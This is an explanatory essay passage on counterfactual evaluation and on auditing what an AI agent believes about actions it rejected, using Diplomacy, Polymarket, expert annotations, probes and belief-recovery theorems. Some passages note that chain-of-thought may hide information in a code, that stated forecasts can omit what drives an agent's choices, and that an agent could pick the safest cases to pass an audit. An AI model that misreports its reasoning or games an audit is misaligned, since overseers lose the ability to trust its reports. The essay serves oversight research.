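Exact match is a strict measure, since one misplaced unit makes the whole predicted board count as wrong. But more data barely helped when the other players' orders were hidden. With 320,000 examples, accuracy rose to 93.8% when the model was given every player's orders, but only to 24.4% when it was given the agent's alone. The model had largely learned the rules but couldn't predict the other players' orders.

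All of those boards followed orders that players actually gave. In a separate test of actions not taken, the researchers went back to 504 movement phases and changed the orders of two players in each, one player at a time. They tried random legal orders, orders sampled by how common they were, a change to a single unit's order, and no movement at all. The model predicted the board for the original orders and for the new ones, and the researchers compared the difference between its two predictions with the difference between the engine's two boards.

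Qwen3-8B predicted changes to the board with an F1 score of 44.3% when it saw only the agent's orders and 77.3% when it saw everyone's. F1 combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that the model found. When the new orders made no difference to the board, the model still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time with the other players' orders hidden and 29.4% of the time with them given.

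The engine's answer is more exact than most counterfactuals. Players write their orders at the same time, so changing one player's orders couldn't have affected the others' orders in that phase. The engine can keep those fixed and compute what would have happened in that particular case. A model without access to the other orders can only predict what usually happens, so even an ideal one would get some of these boards wrong. The low score reflects both this uncertainty and mistakes about the effect of the agent's own orders.

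Many of the changed orders are also rejected actions rather than never-taken ones, since players in similar positions have probably given similar orders. The results are therefore more relevant to the support agent's refunds than to its closures.

#### What pretraining adds

The same study tests the pretraining reply directly. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, once from its pretrained state and once from random initial values. These are the F1 scores on changed orders, with the other players' orders hidden:

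| Training examples | Pretrained | From random values |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 43.9% | 22.1% |
| 320,000 | 47.1% | 44.1% |

Pretraining brought in outside knowledge and doubled the score when there was little data. The model's input didn't include a map of the board, so knowing European geography or the game's rules could plausibly have helped. But most of this advantage disappeared with more game records, and neither model reached 50%.

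The reply about regularities is stronger. Diplomacy's rules apply in the same way to every set of orders, including those nobody gave, and the fine-tuned models predicted changes much more accurately once they had all the orders to apply the rules to. This suggests that a world model for the support desk could learn what the payment system does after a refund more easily than what the customer does.

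Prompting a stronger model was not a simple solution. Without fine-tuning, GPT-6-Sol scored 56.5% on changed orders when the other players' orders were hidden, which was better than Qwen3-8B. Supplying the missing orders raised this only to 57.9%, and GPT-6-Sol then predicted a difference in 83.3% of the cases where there was none. Part of the problem was inconsistency, since GPT-6-Sol gave the same set of changes every time in only 3 of 17 groups of identical prompts.

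#### Plans that work only inside the model

The researchers also let an agent play ten phases inside the world model and then had the engine replay its orders. A separate program, DipNet, controlled the agent and also played its six opponents in the engine. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres (the territories that players compete for) as it started with.

| Orders given to Qwen3-8B | Success inside the model | Success when replayed in the engine |
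|---|---|---|
| Every player's | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Only the agent's | 82.8% | 42.2% |

When it played directly in the engine, the agent succeeded 65.0% of the time. The replayed plans did worse, partly because the opponents could react to the real board while the agent followed orders it had chosen on an imagined one. But the model still overestimated the plans' success rate by 40 points. The opponents it imagined apparently resisted less than DipNet did.

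Choosing among several plans made the overestimate worse. As the agent considered more candidate orders, the model's predicted gain for the best one kept growing, but the real gain did not. Taking the maximum over uncertain value estimates has the same effect.

Imagined games were still useful for training a policy. A model trained to imitate the agent's orders from 1,000 successful real games succeeded in 47.5% of 200 test games. Adding 1,000 games played inside the world model raised this to 53.5%, close to the 54.0% from 2,000 real games. But DipNet chose the orders in both kinds of game, so the imagined games could provide good examples of play even where the predicted results were wrong. The improvement in the policy therefore doesn't show that the world model's outcome labels are accurate.

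### A market with no engine

The study's other environment is Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. The models predict whether a price will fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was right 65.5% of the time when it received every trader's orders and 60.2% when it received only the agent's. The drop is smaller than in Diplomacy, partly because the agent's own large order may move the price.

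No engine can compute the price that would have followed a different order. The records omit the offers waiting in the market and the traders' beliefs, so even a complete list of orders doesn't determine the price. The researchers could only compare the models' predictions with average price movements after orders of similar relative size in the log. When they reversed the agent's orders, GPT-6-Sol predicted a price response in the expected direction 84.1% of the time, compared with about 52% for the fine-tuned Qwen models.

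This comparison can't show which model is right. Traders often buy because of news that would have raised the price anyway, so the average movement after a purchase may overstate what the purchase caused. A model that reproduced this association would score well but be wrong about the effect of an order. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish causal effects.

### Asking an expert to fill in the blank

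People can also estimate missing outcomes. An experienced support manager could read a ticket where the agent asked a question and estimate the chance that a refund would have resolved the ticket. Tang and Wiens (2023) developed this idea for off-policy evaluation in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*. They call such judgements counterfactual annotations.

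Adding the annotations to the log as extra records can bias the result. For example, the agent refunds 18% of late-delivery tickets and 2% of the others, and refunds work 90% of the time for late deliveries and 70% for the others. An expert correctly annotates what a refund would have done on all 4,100 late-delivery tickets where the agent asked a question instead. The enlarged log has 14,100 records, 9,100 of them about late deliveries. Even with propensities recalculated for the enlarged log, the estimated success rate of refunding every ticket is 83% instead of 80%, because late deliveries are overrepresented.

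The remedy is to make each ticket count once and to divide its weight between the real outcome and the annotations:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a v_i(a)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x_i)}{\pi_+(a\mid x_i)}\,c_i(a)$$

$c_i(a)$ is the recorded outcome if the agent took action $a$ on ticket $i$, and the expert's annotation otherwise. The shares $v_i(a)$ add up to 1 on each ticket. The denominator $\pi_+(a\mid x)$, the average share that action $a$ receives in situation $x$, replaces the propensity. The estimate is right on average if the annotations are right on average.

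With annotations, the denominator can be above zero even for an action the agent never took. Suppose an expert estimates the outcome of closing the account on each of the original support agent's 10,000 tickets, and each ticket's weight is split equally between its real outcome and this annotation. Then $\pi_+(\text{close})$ is 0.5, and the estimate for "always close" equals the average annotation. If the annotations average 40% and the true rate is 10%, the estimate is 30 points too high. For the policy that refunds 80% of tickets and closes the account on the rest, the estimate is 72% and the true rate is 66%. The error is only 6 points because a fifth of this policy's decisions rely on the expert.

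Annotations can also make a good estimate worse. The log alone puts refunds at 80%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points if we use the self-normalised estimate. Suppose the expert annotates refunds on the 9,000 question tickets, with half of each ticket's weight, and is 10 points too optimistic. The estimate becomes

$$\frac{0.1\times 80\%+0.45\times 90\%}{0.1+0.45}\approx 88\%$$

The annotations reduce the random error but add 8 points of bias. Averaging over thousands of tickets would largely cancel out the expert's random mistakes, but not any optimism shared across the annotations.

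A successor, *CANDOR*, by Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), combines annotations with doubly robust estimation. It finds that imperfect annotations help more in the outcome model than in the weighted part of the estimate. The refund example shows why. An outcome model built from the optimistic annotations predicts 90%, but the 1,000 logged refunds did 10 points worse, so the correction brings the estimate back to 80%. Closures have no logged outcomes to correct with, so their estimate remains the expert's.

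Before using any annotations, the company can test the expert the same way, by showing them the 1,000 refunded tickets without the results, asking for forecasts, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. This would reveal the expert's 10-point optimism about refunds, but someone who judges refunds well may still be wrong about closures.

The reliability of an expert's estimate, like that of a world model's, depends on where the evidence comes from. A manager who has only worked alongside this agent has never seen an account closed, unlike one who used to work at a company that closes accounts. If the manager and a language model agree, their estimates may not be independent evidence, because the model may have learned from text by people who share the manager's opinions. Records of 50 real closures from another company would be a better test of both. They would give that company's success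 rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, although its customers might react differently from this company's.

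## Reading and checking what an agent believes about rejected actions

An auditor who wants to know what the support agent expects closing an account to do can ask it, examine its activations, or watch what it chooses in different tasks. Each method produces a *readout*, a numerical estimate of the agent's forecast, such as 40%. The readout is *faithful* if it matches the forecast that the agent's choices depend on. The forecast is *accurate* if it matches what closing an account would do.

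Suppose closing an account would resolve 40% of tickets. There are four combinations:

| | Agent believes 40% | Agent believes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Readout gives 40% | Faithful readout, true belief | Unfaithful readout, false belief |
| Readout gives 90% | Unfaithful readout, true belief | Faithful readout, false belief |

If the auditor closed some accounts and compared the results with the readout, both cases in the top row would pass, even though in one of them the agent acts on a forecast of 90% and will favor closing many more accounts. If the auditor could instead confirm that the readout matches the agent's belief, both faithful cases would pass, including one where the belief is wrong by 50 points. Incentives for honest reports can help make a readout faithful without making the belief true.

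### Stated forecasts

Asking the agent takes the least effort. Many language models also write a *chain of thought* before answering, which may discuss options they then reject. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three reasons this text may not match the model's computation. The model may justify a decision it has already made, the text may support the computation without describing it, or the text may carry information in a hidden code. The paper also finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

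One common test plants a cue in the prompt, such as a hint at the answer, and checks whether a model that followed the cue mentions it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that a model may leave out the cue because it had limited room to write, so its explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A method from 2025 makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Other methods compare the explanation with the model's activations, but they check only a few chosen signals, so a match covers only part of the computation. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so a long explanation isn't necessarily faithful.

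Comparing stated beliefs with choices is more directly relevant to forecasts. In their grid-navigation task, Okcu and colleagues tracked the model's preferred action as it reasoned, along with six reports about its current state. The preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one report changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). The model switched from an optimal action to a worse one 161 times, and all six reports stayed correct in 66 of those cases. The reports did help predict when the model's choice was about to get worse, but an auditor who saw six correct reports could not conclude that the choice was based on them.

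A model's behavior can also change while its stated probabilities stay nearly the same. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave models fabricated evidence about questions they had no way of answering. As the evidence became more elaborate, the rate at which they committed to an answer changed by 48 percentage points, while their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points away from 50%. An audit of the stated probabilities would have missed almost all of the change in behavior.

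More capable models seem to do better. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred the probability at which each model switched from one action to the other. The strongest model came closest to the switching point its instructions implied. Weaker models switched at different probabilities when the researchers reworded the task without changing its meaning. A stated 30% chance of success could lead such a model to act under one wording but not under another.

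*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for knowledge that an agent uses but doesn't state. If the stated probability contains everything the agent knows about some fact $\theta$, then its action $a$ shouldn't help anyone predict that fact once they have the stated probability $P_S$:

$$a\perp\theta\mid P_S(\theta\mid x)$$

The test fits one model that predicts the fact from the agent's stated probability, and a second that also uses the agent's action. If the second model predicts better, the agent has information that its stated probability leaves out.

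For a rejected refund, $\theta$ is whether the refund would have worked. The condition then has the same form as the assumption of no hidden confounding, so the company can't test it from the log. It could test it by recording the agent's preferred action and then giving refunds at random. In the earlier example, the agent notices how patient customers sound. It might still state a 60% chance of success for every refund, but random refunds would work on 80% of the tickets where it preferred a refund and on about 58% of those where it preferred a question. The stated 60% is correct on average, but it leaves out information that affects the agent's choices.

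### Predictions for every candidate, outcomes for one

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, describe a system that makes a prediction for each candidate action before the agent acts. The underlying language model never changes. The system stores what it learns as separate rules of the form "if condition $C$ holds, action $A$ produces consequence $Y$". A typical decision works as follows:

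1. The agent forms a list of candidate actions without access to the rules.
2. The language model predicts the outcome of each candidate.
3. Any validated rules that apply to a candidate correct its prediction.
4. The system selects an action, executes it and compares the result with what it predicted.

In a simulated household, for example, the system learned from examples with bread and lettuce that cooling an object works only if the agent is holding it at the open fridge. When a later task required a cool mug, a version without learned rules predicted that cooling would work from across the kitchen. It tried this, nothing happened, and it never finished the task. The version with the rule predicted that this would have no effect, walked to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions. Over 134 household tasks, the rules raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 44.8% to 76.1%.

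These records are better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. The system makes each prediction before it sees the result, and when a rule changes an action, the system stores the rule, the prediction and the outcome together. Program code applies the rule, so there is little doubt that the rule affected the choice. But the language model's own predictions may not be the reason for its proposals, because it proposes an action in one call and predicts outcomes in another.

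In a set of puzzles with keys and locked doors, the system predicts the results of five candidate actions per decision but executes only one action, so at least four predictions have no outcome to be checked against. An auditor can read the predictions for the rejected actions but can't tell from the record whether they were right.

A later action may test the rule behind a rejected prediction. The system can also run an experiment if the answer would change what it does next. In the key puzzles, without these experiments, the most important rules never gained independent support and performance stayed at the level of the original model. In the household tasks, the system ran no deliberate experiments, and its rules could block an action whose precondition seemed unmet, so a false rule could prevent the trial that would refute it.

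Wang and colleagues guard against circular support for rules. A rule normally needs support from at least two different objects in at least two episodes before it can guide later tasks. The event that suggested the rule isn't enough on its own to validate it, and a success that came from following the rule doesn't count as new independent support.

### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe multiplies a network's activations by a set of weights and adds up the results. Its developers choose the weights so that the output matches a set of labels. For a probe meant to read the agent's forecast for a refund, the ideal label would be the forecast itself, which the developers don't know.

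Each substitute has a drawback. If the labels are the 1,000 logged refund results, the probe learns to predict refunds, possibly from information the agent has but doesn't use. If the labels are the agent's stated forecasts, the probe learns to reproduce any unfaithful ones. Labels from the agent's later behaviour avoid both problems, but they describe what the agent does, not what it expected from the alternatives.

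A probe fitted to taken actions may also read the wrong quantity for rejected actions. For example, one activation might hold the agent's forecast for a refund, and another its forecast for whatever it is about to do. The two are equal on every ticket where the agent gives a refund, so a probe that reads either one will fit all 1,000 refunds equally well, including any held back for testing. But if the agent expects 60% from a refund and 85% from a question, it asks the question. A probe that reads the first activation then returns the correct refund forecast of 60%, while one that reads the second returns 85%.

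Developers can check what a probe reads by changing the activation and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected. The Sokoban study did this for plans.

### Plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* trained probes for two concepts on every square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The labels for each concept are up, down, left, right and never. The researchers ran the agent for 3,000 episodes and labelled each square by what the agent did later in the same episode. In tests on another 1,000 episodes, the probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. This suggests that the information came from the agent and not from the probes computing a plan themselves.

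The researchers then designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To change the agent's plan, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used weights from untrained probes.

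| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the readout is faithful, because changing the decoded plan changes what the agent does. But it concerns the plan the agent is following, and the labels make it hard to get similar evidence about plans the agent rejected. If the agent considers pushing a box along a corridor and decides against it, and no box moves along there later, the correct label for those squares is "never", the same as for squares it never considered. Even a perfect probe would therefore not show that the agent had considered the corridor.

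Discarded routes do appear briefly in the decoded plan before the agent replaces them. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would have blocked the corridor and made the level impossible. The decoded plan changed to a longer route within a few steps of internal computation. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent evaluated the first route and found it infeasible. That is reasonable, but the probes decoded only the two routes, not a forecast that the corridor would be blocked. Training a probe for such forecasts would require labels for rejected pushes, which researchers could get by branching the game.

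### Recovering beliefs from choices

An auditor without access to activations can still ask the agent to pursue different goals and observe what it does. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at achieving a wide range of goals, an observer can work out from its choices, within a margin of error, how its environment responds to actions.

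Their method gives the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be met. In a version for account closures, the agent has to close accounts on ten tickets of the same kind. It makes one opening move to bet that at most $r$ closures will work, or a different one to bet that more than $r$ will. The auditor offers this choice for each $r$ and records only the opening move.

If the agent expects each closure to work 40% of the time, it puts the chance of at most three successes at 38% and the chance of at most four at 63%. It will therefore bet on "more than $r$" when $r$ is 3 and on "at most $r$" when $r$ is 4. The switch between 3 and 4 shows that its forecast is between about 35% and 45%. With 100 closures instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide. The auditor can learn this without closing any accounts.

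Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem includes a failure rate $\delta$. The agent must achieve every goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, for goals with up to $n$ subgoals in sequence. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, the estimate $\hat P$ recovered from the agent's choices satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

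For a true probability of 40% and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 24 percentage points with 10 subgoals, 7 with 100 and 2 with 1,000. For rare outcomes, this limit is larger relative to the true probability. With a 1% outcome and 100 subgoals, it is 1.5 points, which is more than the probability. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can meet the performance requirement without having learned some rare consequences, and these could include harms.

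The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Closing an account that nobody can reopen breaks the last of these conditions. The original proof also requires the agent to respond the same way every time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state. When the agent chooses at random, the auditor looks at which opening move is more probable. The estimate is less precise, and the failure rate has to be below one half.

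The most demanding assumption is that the agent is competent. To apply the bound to closures, the auditor needs to know that the agent would do well at goals that involve closing accounts, which is doubtful if it has never closed one. Richens and colleagues found that their method could work even when agents failed completely at some goals. They trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, and recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. But the training data came from a random policy, which tries every action, so the experiment didn't test beliefs about actions that the data could never contain.

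They also describe a version that assumes the agent performs well according to its own model of the world, whether or not that model is true. The same questions then recover the agent's model. This version is better suited to auditing beliefs about actions the agent never took, but it shows only what those beliefs are, not whether they are correct. An agent that wrongly expects 90% of closures to work would switch bets at the points that fit a 90% forecast.

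#### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove a contrasting result for *myopic* agents, which only have to reach a goal with their next action. Even if such an agent always acts optimally, its choices don't narrow the range of values the environment's probabilities could have.

The support agent's everyday choices show only which action it ranks first. If it always gives a refund, it could forecast 80% for refunds and 79% for closures, or 80% and 0%, or 5% and 1%. Myopic agents can still have accurate forecasts, but an auditor has to find another way to read them.

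### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is good at everything. They prove that, whatever margin is set, an agent whose fixed policy isn't optimal and depends only on its current state and goal will fail by more than that margin on some long enough goal. Their method therefore checks one *transition* at a time, meaning one action in one state leading to one next state.

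The questions are similar, but the agent now chooses between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$. If it expects 40% of ten closures to work, four successes is the most likely number. It prefers four to three, and it also prefers four to five. The auditor looks for the first $r$ at which the agent prefers the lower number, which is 4 here, and estimates the forecast as

$$\hat P=\frac{r+0.5}{n+1}=\frac{4.5}{11}\approx 41\%$$

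For a transition that passes the check, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With 100 repetitions, a true probability of 40% and a failure rate of 1%, the new limit is 0.75 points, compared with about 7 points from the earlier formula. If the failure rate is 10%, it rises to 3.6 points.

However, the check needs an outside estimate of the true probability. The algorithm uses the agent's choices to work out a range, and certifies the transition only if the true probability lies in it. Lu and colleagues suggest estimating that probability from a simulator, logged data or targeted tests. The company could estimate it for refunds from 1,000 logged cases, if confounding isn't a problem. The company has no comparable data for closures, so it could recover a forecast from the agent's choices but couldn't certify it.

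Some agents in the experiments had gaps in their knowledge. The researchers built each agent's model from 4,000 samples of random movement and assigned equal probabilities to all next states wherever the agent had no data, much like the programmer's 50% for closing accounts. The error fell for certified transitions as the goals got longer, but stayed high for the rest. In a larger maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but often went in circles when it had to find a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

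Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals in the real world, there is a false model of the world in which the same choices are close to optimal. Someone who sees only the choices could adopt that model and wrongly conclude that the agent understands its environment.

### Contradictions and coherent falsehoods

Even without outcomes, an auditor can compare an agent's forecasts with one another. Suppose the support agent predicts that closing the account would resolve 90% of all tickets, 60% of those about late deliveries and 80% of the rest. Late deliveries make up half the tickets, so the last two figures imply 70% overall, not 90%. At least one of the three forecasts must be off by 10 points or more, because if all three were closer than that, the overall forecast would be less than 20 points from the average of the other two.

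The auditor can also ask for the chance that closing the account resolves the ticket and the customer stays with the company. That can't be higher than the chance that closing the account resolves the ticket. The auditor can also reword a question to see whether the answer changes, or compare the agent's forecasts with its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether a nearly rational decision maker could hold the model's stated beliefs and still act as the model does. For example, if the support agent wants only to resolve tickets, it has no reason to give a refund when it forecasts an 80% chance that a refund will resolve the ticket and a 90% chance that closing the account will.

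A contradiction between forecasts shows that something is wrong, but not which forecast to change. The contradiction may also come from the readout. If a weaker model answers two wordings of a question differently, it might have one stable belief that it reports badly, or no stable belief at all.

A forecast can pass every check and still be wrong. The programmer's initial 50% for closing accounts would pass if the agent gave the same figure for late deliveries, for other tickets and for all tickets together. A forecast of 90% in every group would also pass, though the two can't both be right. If the agent's stated forecast, a probe and the agent's bets all indicate 90%, the auditor has good evidence that the agent believes 90%, but that belief may still be false.

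### Checking a forecast of rare harm

Suppose the agent forecasts that fewer than 5% of account closures would harm the customer, for example by cutting off access to something they have paid for. The auditor has confirmed that the agent believes this, and now wants to know how many harmless closures are needed to support the forecast with 95% confidence.

If the true rate of harm were 5%, each closure would have a 95% chance of being harmless, and $n$ independent closures would all be harmless with probability $0.95^n$. The auditor wants this to be no more than 5%:

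$$0.95^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

So 59 harmless closures are enough, or about 60. If the true rate were 5% or higher, a run that long without any harm would happen at most one time in 20. The same calculation gives the highest rate of harm that the auditor can't rule out after a given number of harmless closures:

| Harmless closures, with no harmful ones | Highest rate of harm not ruled out |
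|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

An accurate forecast can easily fail this test. If the true rate of harm is 1%, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 59 closures causes harm. The auditor could plan for this by running a larger trial from the start. The forecast can then pass with one harmful case in 93 closures, or two in 124.

The closures also have to be independent and representative. If all sixty branched from the same practice ticket, the company would learn a lot about one simulated customer but little about the others. If the agent chose which accounts to close, it might pick the safest ones, so the company should choose at random from the tickets that the forecast covers. To check a forecast of under 5% separately for late deliveries and for other tickets, the company would need about 60 harmless closures in each group.

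Running the trial puts real customers at risk. If the true rate is 5%, about three of the 59 closures would harm a customer. If it is 40%, the first harmful closure would probably come within two tickets. The company could stop there, because the forecast would already have failed the 59-closure test.

If the company closed accounts at random on 1% of tickets, it would need about 5,900 tickets to collect 59 closures. The support agent's existing log contains no closures, so the auditor cannot rule out any rate of harm (first row of the table).
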